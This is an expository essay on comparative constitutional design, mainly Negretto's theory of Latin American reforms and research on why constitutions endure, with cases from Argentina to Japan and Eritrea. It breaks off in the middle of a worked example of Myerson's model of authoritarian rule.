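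A member government's consent is also little evidence that the people under it consented. Riker thought that American federalism had allowed the states to maintain slavery and later segregation. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism, he ended his 1964 book by telling readers who disapproved of racism in the United States to disapprove of federalism too, though he softened this view after the civil-rights reforms.

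Nova Scotia's legislature took the province into Canada without holding an election on the question. At the first chance to vote, in September 1867, opponents of the union won 18 of the province's 19 seats in the federal parliament and 36 of the 38 in its own assembly. They asked Britain to let the province leave, and Britain refused. In 1869 the Canadian government offered Nova Scotia more money, and Joseph Howe, who had led the opposition, joined the federal cabinet.

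## Party interest and shared goals in Latin American constitutions

Riker had 18 working federations to compare. Latin America offers far more material because its politicians often rewrite their constitutions. The average constitution has lasted about 77 years in Europe, nearly five times as long as in Latin America. Frequent change also makes the exact wording matter more. Negretto (2015), in *La política del cambio constitucional en América Latina*, the Spanish edition of *Making Constitutions*, points out that judges and officials gradually develop accepted ways of reading a text that lasts. Where a text may be replaced within ten years, politicians try to get every detail of their powers into writing.

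Since 1978, Latin American countries have adopted constitutional rules that seem to contradict each other, often in the same document. Many reforms made it easier for smaller parties to compete for the presidency and gave Congress more control over ministers. Many also gave presidents more power over legislation or let them stand for re-election. Negretto explains this mixture with a theory that includes both shared needs and power.

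### Two levels of choice

Politicians of all parties have some interest in a constitution that works, because none gains from governing a country in chaos. They can usually agree on a general aim, such as stable government, quicker decisions or a fairer chance for excluded groups. The aim depends on how the old constitution failed. If presidents could not get laws through Congress during repeated economic crises, most parties may accept that presidents need more influence over legislation.

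Shared goals still leave the details open. Parties may agree that a president should have broad support, for example, but a winning candidate could need 50 per cent of the vote, or 45, or 40 with a clear lead. Nobody knows which rule would work best, so each party can favour the one that helps it, sincerely or cynically. The parties' relative power settles this distributional conflict. Negretto's first level, shared goals, is therefore close to Hardin's idea of common needs, and his second, the choice of specific rules, is close to Knight's theory of bargaining.

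Negretto expects party interest to matter less when the reform responds to a crisis of the constitution itself, and when the drafters are unsure how they will do in future elections. According to Sánchez Staniak's (2014) review of the book, this uncertainty is high when the election for the constituent assembly upsets the recent pattern of party support and the next general election is not close, and low when neither is true. Buchanan and Tullock also relied on uncertainty, but they attributed it to the long life of the rules, whereas Negretto's drafters mostly look one or two elections ahead.

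### Why partners produce mixed rules

Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most votes becomes president, so if three candidates get 42, 35 and 23 per cent, the first wins. If the winner must have a majority, the top two go to a run-off, and the second may win with the third candidate's supporters. Large parties therefore tend to prefer plurality rule, while smaller ones favour run-offs. A party that expects to hold the presidency also wants presidents to have strong powers and be allowed to seek re-election, and its weaker rivals usually want the opposite.

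These invented numbers show what the president's party and the main opposition would gain or lose from two changes.

| Change to the constitution | President's party | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow re-election | +6 | −4 |
| Introduce a run-off | −2 | +5 |
| Both | +4 | +1 |

If the president's party can change the constitution alone, it only allows re-election. If it needs the opposition's support, the two sides pair re-election with a rule that helps the president's rivals beat him. Neither change could pass by itself, because re-election alone would hurt the opposition and the other rule alone would hurt the president's party. Both sides gain if the two pass together.

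A similar exchange helps explain the growth of presidents' power over legislation. Run-offs encourage more parties to compete, which makes the president less likely to have a majority in Congress. Negretto (2018), in *La reforma del presidencialismo en América Latina*, reports that the effective number of parties in the region's congresses rose from 2.7 in 1940–77 to 3.7 in 1994–2009. This measure gives larger parties more weight. A president without a majority can achieve little unless he has some way of getting Congress to act. Reformers have therefore let presidents set deadlines for votes on urgent bills, issue decrees with the force of law, or put proposals to a referendum. The president's party was also the most influential member of nearly every reform coalition, so it could usually insist on such powers.

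### Sixty-eight reforms

Negretto tested the theory on 68 constitutional replacements and amendments in 18 countries between 1900 and 2008. *Un nuevo comparatismo para el nuevo constitucionalismo latinoamericano* (Busquets and Sarlo, 2018) reports that he chose reforms passed by elected civilian parties and in force while more than one independent party competed for office. This excludes texts written by military governments, such as Chile's 1980 constitution.

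He looked at four choices: how restrictive the rule for electing the president is, how freely presidents can be re-elected, and how much power they have over legislation and over other matters, such as appointments. The main explanatory variable is the smallest number of parties that could pass the reform. If three parties hold 55, 30 and 15 per cent of the seats, the largest can act alone where a simple majority is enough, but needs a partner where the rule is two-thirds.

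The analysis controls for the existing rule, the rules in neighbouring countries, ethnic diversity, inflation and economic growth. It also controls for the largest party's age and ideology, and for whether voters could choose between candidates of the same party, a choice that weakens party leaders.

According to Sánchez Staniak's summary of the results, plurality elections and looser limits on re-election were more likely when one party could pass a reform alone. When a party needed partners, the reform was more likely to introduce a run-off or something similar, restrict re-election and give the president more power over legislation. Inherited rules and imitation of neighbours mattered little. Reviewers of the book describe the result for the president's other powers differently, so it is safer not to rely on it. In an earlier version of the study, Negretto's *Political Parties and Institutional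 Design* (2009), every reform that needed more than three parties produced a majority rule for presidential elections.

The estimates are good evidence that partners matter, but party systems were changing over the same period. Among the reforms in the 2009 study, the effective number of parties was 2.1 before 1978 and 3.5 afterwards. Coalitions therefore became common in the same decades as run-offs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having partners from that of changing ideas about good elections. It is reassuring that the estimated effect of partners on legislative powers fell only slightly when Negretto allowed for time in the 2009 study.

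The finding on re-election looks weakest. Most reforms since 1978 needed at least two parties, yet by Negretto's own later count, 12 of the 19 changes to re-election rules between 1978 and 2014 loosened them. Presidents evidently wanted looser rules badly enough to make concessions for them. Sitting presidents who stood again won 79 per cent of their elections between 1978 and 2008.

Busquets and Sarlo compared two reforms in Uruguay. In 1967, two parties with about 90 per cent of the vote between them kept plurality elections. By the time of the 1997 amendment, three parties each held about a third of Congress. Two of them, with a smaller party's help, introduced a run-off despite opposition from the third, the left-wing Broad Front. Negretto would predict a run-off when reformers need more partners. But the rule on re-election stayed the same both times, although the coalitions were very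 different. Busquets and Sarlo attribute this to long-established parties, inherited rules and the example of neighbouring countries. They found only partial support for Negretto's account of the president's legislative powers, which they think grew in 1967 and stayed level in 1997. Negretto counts the 1997 reform as an increase because it strengthened the president's veto, and Uruguay fits his account better if the reform is classified that way.

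They also found inconsistencies in his data. For example, he counts Argentina's return to its 1853 constitution after the 1955 coup as a new constitution, but not Uruguay's return to its 1967 constitution in the 1980s. A few disputed cases are unlikely to overturn results based on 68 cases, though they matter more than they would in a sample of thousands.

### Argentina twice, Colombia and Ecuador

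In 1949 Argentina's constitution barred Juan Perón, a popular president, from a second consecutive term. His party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the constitutional convention, and the main opposition party, the Radicals, walked out. The new constitution removed the bar, made elections more restrictive and strengthened the president's control over his party and the government. Perón won again in 1951 with more than 60 per cent of the vote.

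Another Peronist president, Carlos Menem, wanted the same change in 1993. He also led the largest party and expected to win, but he needed two-thirds of both chambers to call a convention and did not have them in the lower one, so the Radicals could block him. Their leader, the former president Raúl Alfonsín, had reason to negotiate because Menem had called a non-binding referendum on reform and looked likely to win it. Their deal let Menem run for one consecutive re-election and cut the term from six years to four. The Radicals got an extra senator for each province, who would come from the second-placed party, and an elected mayor for the city of Buenos Aires, where they were strong. The two sides compromised on the rules for presidential elections. A candidate would win outright with 45 per cent of the vote, or with 40 per cent and a ten-point lead, and otherwise there would be a run-off.

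Some of these concessions proved valuable. Negretto notes that until 2015 no candidate from the president's party won the Buenos Aires mayoralty. In Menem's first term the federal government took over provincial governments seven times, six by decree. The reform gave that decision to Congress, and Negretto counted only two takeovers afterwards. By contrast, Congress's new power to dismiss the chief of the cabinet has hardly limited presidents. The reform also wrote the president's power to legislate by decree into the constitution, and Menem and his successors used it often.

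The two Argentine cases are the best evidence in the book for the role of power. The same party wanted the same thing both times, but the result changed when it needed another party's support. Other things had also changed in the forty-five years between the two cases, but it is hard to see why Menem would have offered the Radicals so much if he had had Perón's majority.

Colombia's reform began in a crisis in which drug traffickers and guerrillas were killing judges, candidates and police officers. Successive governments had failed to keep order, although presidents had very strong powers. In December 1990 Colombians elected a 70-member assembly in which no party had a majority. The Liberals, who held the presidency, won 25 seats, and a party formed by the M-19 guerrillas, who had laid down their arms that March, won 19. After this result, no party could be confident about the next election.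 The assembly introduced a run-off, banned presidential re-election altogether, and strengthened Congress and the courts.

Ecuador's crisis was a years-long conflict between minority presidents and hostile congresses. In February 1997, Congress removed President Abdalá Bucaram after six months in office. The larger parties in the assembly that followed expected to do well at the next election. They made the rules for electing presidents more restrictive and gave the president more power. The table shows how Negretto's 2018 article classifies each reform.

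| | Argentina 1994 | Colombia 1991 | Ecuador 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share needed to win the presidency | raised | raised | lowered |
| Limits on re-election | looser | tighter | no change |
| Congress's control over the cabinet | greater | greater | smaller |
| President's power over legislation | greater | smaller | greater |

All three reforms needed the support of more than one party, but only Argentina's has the typical mixture. Colombia's assembly reduced the president's power over legislation, though it left him with a lot, and Ecuador's made the electoral rules more restrictive. Negretto attributes the differences to the kind of crisis and the degree of uncertainty. This explanation is convincing as history but less useful for prediction, because someone has to decide what kind of crisis a country is having before its reformers have responded to it.

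### Venezuela: a majority with no need of partners

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 promising a new constitution. In April 1999, 88 per cent of voters voted to call a constituent assembly, although more than 60 per cent of the electorate did not vote. Voters also approved the government's proposed voting system, in which people voted for individual candidates and those with the most votes took the seats.

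Suppose a state has five seats and 100,000 voters, each with five votes. If 60,000 of them vote for the same five government candidates, each candidate gets 60,000 votes and no opponent can get more than 40,000. The government side wins all five seats, compared with three under a proportional system. Chávez's supporters handed out lists telling voters whom to choose, while the opposition's votes were scattered over hundreds of candidates. Estimates of the government side's vote that July range from just over half to about two-thirds, depending on how votes for individuals are added up. The government side won more than 120 of the 131 seats.

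The assembly lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed one consecutive re-election, kept plurality elections, gave the president more power over legislation and reduced Congress's control over the cabinet. Every change Negretto records favoured the president. In December, 72 per cent of voters approved the text on a turnout of about 44 per cent, so about a third of the electorate voted for it.

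This fits Negretto's prediction for a dominant party. But the voting system may have mattered less than the seat count suggests, because the assembly decided by simple majority and Chávez's side would probably have had one under a proportional system too. The larger majority freed his side from its own allies. A small coalition partner could have demanded changes if his side had held 53 per cent of the seats, but not when it held more than 90 per cent.

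Sánchez Staniak asks whether Venezuela in 1999 is directly comparable with Argentina in 1949. The balance of power was similar, but the reasons for reform were not. Argentina's existing constitution had not broken down, whereas most Venezuelans had lost faith in the parties that had governed them for forty years. Negretto expects such a crisis to encourage cooperation, yet Chávez's side cooperated with nobody. A crisis seems to moderate party interest only when no side can act alone. According to the *Smith Negretto Exchange* (2021), a later volume that Negretto edited concludes that constitution-making tends to go badly when it relies on popular votes without deals between rival elites.

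Chávez could still lose a popular vote. In December 2007 voters narrowly rejected a package of amendments that would have removed the limit on presidential re-election. In February 2009 he held another referendum, on removing the limits for the president and other elected offices, and won with 55 per cent.

### Chile: agreement on the need, twice over

Chile came closest to separating Negretto's two levels, because its voters answered separate questions about them. In October 2020, a year after mass protests began, 78 per cent of those voting supported a new constitution. Voters later rejected both drafts they were offered.

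The first draft of Chile's new constitution was written by a convention of 155 members, elected in May 2021, which had to approve each article by a two-thirds vote. The right won only 37 seats, too few to block an article, and left-wing parties, independents and Indigenous representatives wrote the text largely without it. Their draft would have replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber of regions and recognised Indigenous justice systems. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

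For the second attempt, a commission of experts appointed by Congress prepared a draft that left and right could both accept, and an elected council of 51 then revised it. In the May 2023 council election, the Republicans, a hard-right party that had opposed replacing the old constitution, won 35 per cent of the vote and 23 seats, and the traditional right won 21 per cent and 11 seats. Together they held more than the three-fifths of seats needed to approve articles without the left. They added measures their supporters liked, such as exempting main homes from property tax. In December 2023, 56 per cent of voters rejected this draft too, and the 1980 constitution, much amended since the dictatorship, stayed in force.

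Both groups of drafters acted as the theory predicts a group will when it can ignore its rivals, but their drafts failed because voters also had to approve them. Negretto counts only parties in the assembly when working out how many are needed to pass a reform, which leaves out Chile's voters, whose refusal decided the outcome. Menem and Alfonsín did not face this problem because Argentina's 1994 constitution took effect without a referendum.

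The 78 per cent vote for a new constitution in Chile's 2020 plebiscite is weaker evidence of a shared goal than it looks. Voting was voluntary, only about half the electorate voted, and about 5.9 million people supported a new constitution. Voting was compulsory in 2022, and about 7.9 million rejected the draft. Many of them had probably never wanted a new constitution. Those who had wanted one could reject the draft without disaster, because their breakdown value, what they would get if it failed, was the constitution they had lived under for decades.

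### El Salvador: one party and three predictions

Nayib Bukele won a second term as president of El Salvador in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. His party, New Ideas, won about 71 per cent of the vote for the legislature and 54 of its 60 seats. The previous legislature, which New Ideas also controlled, had cut the number of seats from 84 and changed the formula for allocating them in a way that favours large parties.

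The constitution had required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, with an election in between. In January 2025 the legislature removed this requirement, so that three-quarters of its members could amend the constitution without waiting for an election. On 31 July it voted by 57 to 3 to allow unlimited presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six, abolish the run-off, and hold presidential, legislative and local elections together from 2027.

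Negretto's *Choosing how to choose presidents* (2006), a study of 49 constitutional changes, argues that dominant and large parties choose plurality rule and hold presidential and legislative elections at the same time. His *Making Constitutions* adds that such parties loosen limits on re-election. El Salvador's ruling party did all three, long after Negretto's predictions and in a country that had used run-offs for decades. This is the theory's clearest success outside its original data.

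Bukele's party was able to keep him in office in 2024 without the new text, though. In 2021 it had replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and the new judges ruled that he could stand again despite the ban on consecutive terms. The 2025 amendment wrote this permission into the constitution and extended it.

### Telling a need from an excuse

New Ideas also claimed to be serving the public. Its legislators argued that holding all elections together would save money, and that legislators and mayors could already run for re-election as often as they liked. Every party in these cases had arguments of this sort. The shared level of Negretto's theory can explain any reform if a researcher takes them all at face value, but it has no explanatory use if he dismisses them all.

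A country's needs and its parties' interests also often favor the same reform. Ecuador's large parties thought the country needed stronger presidents, and they expected to supply the next one. Colombia's new parties thought the country needed more open elections, which would also help them. Negretto's reading of both cases is plausible, but so is an explanation based on party interest alone.

Ensminger and Knight faced a similar problem with power, and their solution of finding evidence from before the result works here too. In Argentina, for example, an advisory council set up by President Alfonsín in the 1980s proposed having the president share the job with a head of government who would answer to Congress. His party was still asking for something similar in 1993, when it was in opposition. A party that wants to limit the presidency while holding it is probably not thinking only of the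 next election, although some of Alfonsín's opponents suspected him of looking for a way to stay in power.

In Nicaragua, by contrast, the parties' own prospects explain the changes in presidential election rules much more simply than the country's needs do. In 1995 a divided legislature required 45 per cent of the vote to win the presidency without a run-off, and tightened the limits on re-election. In 2000 the two largest parties made a pact and lowered the figure to 40 per cent, or 35 with a five-point lead. Daniel Ortega, whose Sandinistas were one of those parties, returned to the presidency in 2006 with 38 per cent, which would have meant a run-off under the 1995 rule. By 2014 the Sandinistas held more than two-thirds of the seats, and they restored plurality elections and removed the limits on re-election. To explain these rules by the country's needs, one has to believe that Nicaragua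 needed broadly supported presidents in 1995 and had less and less need of them afterwards.

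## Why some constitutions last: consent, habit and power

Nicaragua's parties rewrote the rule for electing presidents whenever the balance between them shifted. The United States has kept equal votes for each state in the Senate since 1789, even though the population ratio between its largest and smallest states has grown from about thirteen to one to nearly seventy to one. If constitutional rules reflect the balance of power, most constitutions should change when that balance shifts, as Nicaragua's did. If they are conventions, they should outlast shifts in power and become less likely to be replaced as they age. If they rest on consent, constitutions that many groups helped to make should last longest.

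### How long constitutions live

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) set out to list every constitution that independent states had adopted since 1789. They left out Britain and found 792 by 2006, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing amendment procedure, and otherwise as a new constitution.

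Elkins and colleagues found that the average constitution had lasted 17 years. They estimated that half have ended by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50. Their 2009 book, which grew out of this work, puts the median lifespan at 19 years; the publisher's description says nine, which must be a misprint. The average was about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. Negretto's average for Europe is 77 years, so these figures evidently depend a good deal on what one counts. Elkins and colleagues count interim and reinstated texts as new constitutions.

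Hardin's theory implies that the risk of replacement should fall as a constitution ages. The risk does eventually fall, but it peaks at about age ten and again at about thirty-five, and starts to look low only when a constitution is nearly fifty.

Even this fall is weaker evidence for Hardin than it looks, because the average risk can fall without any constitution becoming safer. Suppose half of all countries are stable, with a 1 per cent chance of replacing their constitution each year, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 per cent. After twenty years, 82 per cent of the stable countries still have their first constitution but only 12 per cent of the others do, so the average risk among the survivors is 2.2 per cent. Elkins and colleagues allow for wealth, ethnic divisions and some other differences between countries, but they cannot allow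 for everything that makes a country stable.

The simplest version of the idea that rules mirror power also fits the evidence poorly. Power changes hands when a country moves from dictatorship to democracy or back, yet in the 2007 data a new constitution came within three years of only about half the moves to democracy and a third of the moves to dictatorship. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote, survived the return to democracy with many amendments. Colombia kept one constitution through several changes of regime. Even when a country replaces its constitution, the new one matches the old one on 81 per cent of topics.

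Power does matter, though. Defeat in war, coups and moves towards dictatorship all made a constitution more likely to be replaced. So did a new constitution in a neighbouring country, but that effect may have had more to do with imitation than with power.

### Constitutions that bend

Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and issued another, and few people were ready to defend a text that was three years old. Sixty years later President Fernando Henrique Cardoso also wanted a second term. His supporters twice won three-fifths of the votes in both chambers and amended the 1988 constitution, which is still in force.

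Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. They measured ease of amendment by estimating how much each country's amendment rules would raise the chance of an amendment if countries were otherwise alike. They did not just count amendments, because whatever makes politicians amend a constitution may also make them replace it. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review laws, since judges can adapt a text by reinterpreting it.

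These are the strongest effects in the study, and they fit the contract theorists' view that the parties to a constitution renegotiate as circumstances change. But they fit Knight's theory equally well, because Cardoso got what he wanted. A constitution can last by changing to suit those in power, so a long life does not show that it restrained anybody. Countries also choose their own amendment rules. Parties that trust each other can accept an easy procedure, and their constitution might have lasted even with a harder one.

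Elkins and colleagues expected short constitutions to last longer, because they thought a brief text leaves more room to adapt, but they found that longer ones were slightly more durable. According to Friedman's *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), their 2009 book argues that drafters who work through the details learn more about each other's aims and are then unwilling to waste that effort by starting again. A detailed text also gives people a reason to keep it up to date. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after the finding, so the finding cannot test it.

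The evidence is more mixed for inclusion, the involvement of many groups in making and maintaining a constitution. Constitutions that voters or an elected convention had approved lasted longer in democracies, but not in dictatorships, where a referendum seldom means much. Elkins and colleagues had no direct measure of who took part in the drafting, so they treated foreign occupation as a sign of exclusion and a recent move towards democracy as a sign of inclusion. A recent move towards democracy made little difference. Friedman reports that in the book, constitutions written under occupation were less stable.

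Friedman applies the same ideas to New Hampshire. The colonial assembly adopted its first constitution in 1776 without a popular vote. That constitution had no procedure for amendment and lasted eight years. Town meetings then rejected several drafts of the next one before accepting the version that took effect in June 1784, which provided for a review after seven years and is still in force. The early end of the 1776 constitution proves little, however, because the assembly meant it to last only until the quarrel with Britain was over. Friedman calls his evidence anecdotal.

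### A rule that outlived its bargain

By these measures the American Constitution should have ended long ago, because it is short and hard to amend, and relatively few people helped write it. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was still smoking at 118 and lived to 122.

Equal representation in the Senate has lasted longer than the reasons for it. The small states can no longer stay out of the union or look for a foreign ally. They have also had little reason to fear the larger states, since the states have seldom divided by size. Madison rightly told the convention that the real division was between states that depended on slavery and states that did not. The 37 states admitted since the founding each got two senators, although most had been territories controlled by Congress and had little to bargain with.

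Moe would attribute the rule's survival to veto points. The Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Most other amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the thirteen smallest, with about 4 per cent of the population, could block one. But the other states bypassed Rhode Island's veto under the Articles of Confederation, and nobody has seriously tried to bypass the small states since.

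Hardin's theory helps to explain the difference. In 1788 the Articles were only seven years old and few people had built their plans on them, whereas the parties, the courts and the states have long adapted to the Senate. Age may also protect the rule in a way that Hardin leaves out. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in a review on the history website Bunk, writes that constitutions become "more difficult to amend because people tend to venerate old constitutions". Veneration is a kind of approval, and conventions do not need approval in Hardin's theory.

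The Senate has also changed in ways that did not move seats between states. In 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment transferred the power to choose senators from state legislatures to voters. Allocating seats by population would be much harder, because some states would have to accept a loss, as A would in a move from constitution X to constitution Y. So the small states' interest in equal representation still matters, even though they could not win it today if they had to bargain for it from scratch.

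### When power outlives the rules

In the Senate's case, a rule outlasted the bargaining power that produced it. In "Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions" (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson study the reverse, in which the rules change but the same people stay in control. They distinguish the power that people have under the rules from the power that comes from money, organisation or weapons. An elite that loses the first kind may build up more of the second.

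Suppose a law that holds down farm wages is worth 20 to a district's landowners and has a 50 per cent chance of passing if they and the farm workers have equal power. The landowners can gain a lead in power by spending on bribes, campaigns or hired thugs, and each unit of lead costs them 1. The first unit raises the law's chances by 10 percentage points, the second by 8, the third by 6 and the fourth by 4. The third unit is worth 1.2 to them (6 per cent of 20), which is more than it costs, but the fourth is worth only 0.8, so they stop at three.

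| | Workers' power | Landowners' spending | Chance of the law | Landowners' average gain, less spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before workers can vote | 2 | 5 | 74% | 9.8 |
| After workers can vote | 4 | 7 | 74% | 7.8 |

The vote doubles the workers' power and costs the landowners 2, but the law is as likely to pass as before. The workers do not increase their own effort in response because there are thousands of them and each leaves it to the others, while a few landowners each have a lot at stake. But there is a limit to what the landowners will spend. If the vote raised the workers' power to 8, the landowners would have to spend 11 to keep their lead, which would leave them with 3.8. Spending nothing would be better if the law still had a 20 per cent chance of passing, since that chance would be worth 4 to them.

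Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. The Constitution now banned slavery, and from 1870 it forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. But many planters had kept their land, and white southerners used violence, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to regain political control. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, although the constitutional ban on racial discrimination in voting had not changed.

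This is a good reply to anyone who counts every change in the rules as a defeat for those who had power. But it can be too easy to use, because a theorist could claim after any reform that the old elite is still in charge somewhere. In the South, historians can point to the violence and the new voting laws as evidence. Where nobody can find similar evidence, it is more reasonable to conclude that the reform worked.

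### Does taking part matter?

Consent might help a constitution work better as well as last longer. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011 in *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015). They scored how open the process was at each of three stages: drafting, debate and ratification. A stage got 0 if the ruler or ruling party controlled it, 2 if the public had real influence, and 1 for something in between, for a total of 0 to 6. The average was 2.5. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 1.2 to 1.7 points on a 21-point scale of democracy, depending on how many years after adoption they measured it.

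When the stages were examined separately, only drafting had a consistent effect. Democracy improved after 82 per cent of the constitutions with open drafting, compared with 45 per cent of those for which the public had a say only later. However, only 17 constitutions had open drafting, so 82 per cent is about 14 of them.

It is also hard to tell whether participation or democracy came first. Drafting counted as open if the drafting body was freely elected, and a country that can hold free elections is already some way towards democracy. Eisenstadt and colleagues point out that most countries with the most open processes had been undemocratic beforehand. They also used the number of general strikes before the constitution to isolate the effect of openness. This assumes that strikes affect later democracy only through openness, which is doubtful, because unions that can force a ruler to open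 up the drafting can probably force other concessions too.

Eisenstadt and colleagues concede that early participation may not change the text much. *The Veil of Participation* (2021), by the political scientist Alexander Hudson, traces what happened to public submissions in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland. South Africans sent their constitutional assembly about two million, most of them signatures on petitions. Hudson concludes that submissions seldom change a constitution and that strong parties are the least likely to use them, because they arrive with their own positions and have to bargain with each other. Iceland's 2011 drafting council had no parties, and Hudson found in an earlier article that nearly 10 per cent of the written proposals there changed the draft. But Iceland's parliament, where the parties did sit, never adopted the draft, although two-thirds of voters in a 2012 referendum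 wanted it as the basis of a new constitution.

If submissions rarely affect the text, any benefit of participation must come from something else. Eisenstadt and colleagues suggest that participation gives groups a stake in the result, but also that leaders who open the drafting tend to be more committed to democracy. If the second explanation is right, the leaders' intentions would explain both the participation and the democracy that follows.

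Eisenstadt's later paper with Maboudi, *Being There Is Half the Battle*, puts more weight on which groups take part than on how many people do. Tunisia in 2014 and Colombia in 1991 had little mass participation but included the main groups, and both became more democratic. Participation was widest in Iceland, Egypt in 2012 and Chile in 2016, but none of the three gained a lasting constitution from it. Tunisia's success did not last either. President Kais Saied replaced the 2014 constitution in 2022, after a referendum with a turnout of about 30 per cent.

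### Agreement between rivals

Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, argue that agreement between political elites with different supporters is what matters for liberal democracy. They compare each country's record in the ten years before it began writing a constitution with the ten years after adoption, and ask whether the change was larger where more than one political force had approved the text. Their *Online Appendix to “Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy”* gives the averages for 128 constitutions on a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1.

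| | Ten years before | Ten years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals approved it together (71) | 0.23 | 0.50 | +0.27 |
| One force approved it alone (57) | 0.21 | 0.32 | +0.11 |

The two changes differ by about 0.16. Agreement among three or more forces worked no better than agreement between two. Public consultations and referendums had no clear effect. This contradicts Eisenstadt and colleagues, although the two studies cover different periods and measure participation differently.

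Comparing each country with itself accounts for fixed differences between countries, but it accounts less well for differences in how they were already changing. A country richer than roughly five-sixths of the others was about 10 percentage points more likely than an average one to have a constitution that rivals approved together. Countries with money and peace can hold long talks and public meetings, and they might have become more democratic anyway. When Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer allow for wealth, the strength of civil society and the level of party competition, the benefit of agreement falls to 0.065, which is still unlikely to be due to chance but is well under half the original figure.

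Whether the remaining benefit comes from consent is also debatable. Rivals usually write a constitution together because neither can do it alone, as was the case with the Radicals and Menem in Argentina. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer find that such constitutions give more power to the legislature, which protects whoever loses the next election. They also expect the benefit to be largest in the first years, while the political forces that made the deal are still present and about as strong as before, because a government that becomes stronger than its partners may break the deal. Their explanation of why agreement helps therefore depends on a balance of power.

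### Eritrea and Japan

Eritrea became independent in 1993 after a thirty-year war. The following year its government set up a commission of about fifty members to draft a constitution. By the commission's account, more than half a million people in a country of about three million attended its meetings at home and abroad. An assembly of over 500 delegates, including Eritreans living overseas, ratified the text in May 1997.

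Eritrea's government never put its constitution into effect. After war with Ethiopia broke out in 1998, it postponed the elections. In September 2001 it arrested eleven senior officials who had called on it to apply the constitution, and closed the private newspapers. President Isaias Afwerki announced in 2014 that the country would draft another constitution. Eritrea has never held a national election.

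The war is part of the explanation, but it ended in 2000 and the constitution still did not take effect. Nobody in Eritrea could make Isaias apply it. His party was the only legal one, so the half million people at the meetings had no organisation through which to learn whether the others would join a protest. On Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's theory, a text that only one political force approved had poor prospects however many people had discussed it. The case is difficult for any theory in which taking part makes citizens attached enough to a constitution to protect it.

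Japan's constitution has lasted even though foreign occupation officials drafted it, no referendum was held on it, and its amendment rule is strict. Haiti's 1918 constitution, adopted under American occupation, lasted fourteen years. Elkins and colleagues argue that such constitutions are weak because the outside enforcer eventually leaves.

In January 1947, during the occupation, MacArthur told Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, that the Japanese could review their constitution between one and two years after it came into force. Yoshida's government let the chance pass. By the time the occupation ended in 1952, Japan had held several elections under the new rules, and parties of the left had become attached to the clause renouncing war. The conservatives who governed from 1955 wanted to revise the constitution, but for most of the following decades they lacked the two-thirds majorities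 they needed.

Galligan and Versteeg add that the Supreme Court's restraint may have helped Japan's constitution last. The judges have struck down little more than a dozen statutes in nearly eighty years, so governments have had less reason to replace it. West Germany's 1949 constitution, which the Allies also supervised, survived through amendment instead, and its parliament has changed it more than sixty times.

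Between 2016 and 2019, parties that favoured revising the constitution held two-thirds of the seats in both houses of Japan's parliament, but they never sent voters an amendment. They disagreed about what to change, and opinion polls gave them little confidence that they would win a referendum.

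## What rulers without rivals have written

President Isaias of Eritrea has governed for more than thirty years without a constitution in force. Most other dictators have a constitution, and many wrote their own. Moe's theory easily explains why a dictator would write rules for everyone else, but it is harder to see why he would write rules for himself when he can govern by decree and repeal them whenever he likes.

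### What a dictator can use a constitution for

In *Constitutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, Ginsburg and Simpser (2013) describe four uses of a constitution. One is as an operating manual, which tells officials how to run the state. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, amended the constitution in 2005 to allow more than one candidate for president. To nominate a candidate, a party needed 5 per cent of the seats in each chamber of parliament, which only Mubarak's party had. Other legal parties could still take part in the first election, but the Muslim Brotherhood, the strongest opposition group, was not a legal party. Ginsburg points out in a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect that officials could follow these rules exactly and keep Mubarak in power. Mubarak won with about 89 per cent of the vote.

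A constitution can also be a billboard that advertises the government's intentions. In 1993 China amended its constitution to say that it practised a "socialist market economy", which signalled to investors and local officials that the market reforms would continue. As a blueprint, a constitution describes a society that does not exist yet. The 1977 Soviet constitution described a future classless society that would govern itself. As window dressing, a constitution hides what the government does. *The Content of Authoritarian Constitutions* (2014) gives the example of North Korea, whose constitution lists freedoms that might surprise its citizens.

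One text can serve several of these purposes. Mubarak's amendment, for example, also looked democratic enough to hold off American pressure for a while. But a manual is useful only to a ruler who needs officials, and the other three uses work only if he has an audience whose opinion matters to him. Ginsburg concludes that rules matter even in dictatorships because "no single person rules absolutely".

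### A ruler who needs to be believed

Myerson explains why a leader might go further and accept rules that others can enforce against him. Myerson's model begins before the leader has power.

In an example with Myerson's numbers, an island's ruler collects 90 a year. About once every five years a challenger appears and the two sides fight. Each side has captains who bring soldiers, and equal forces have an equal chance of winning. Fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone values money a year from now about 5 per cent less than money today.

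Suppose each side has 30 captains. A captain pays 5 for an even chance of a post under the winner, so he will fight only if the post is worth at least 10 to him. Given the later battles he will have to fight, that requires a salary of 2.5 a year. Thirty captains therefore cost the ruler 75 a year and leave him 15.

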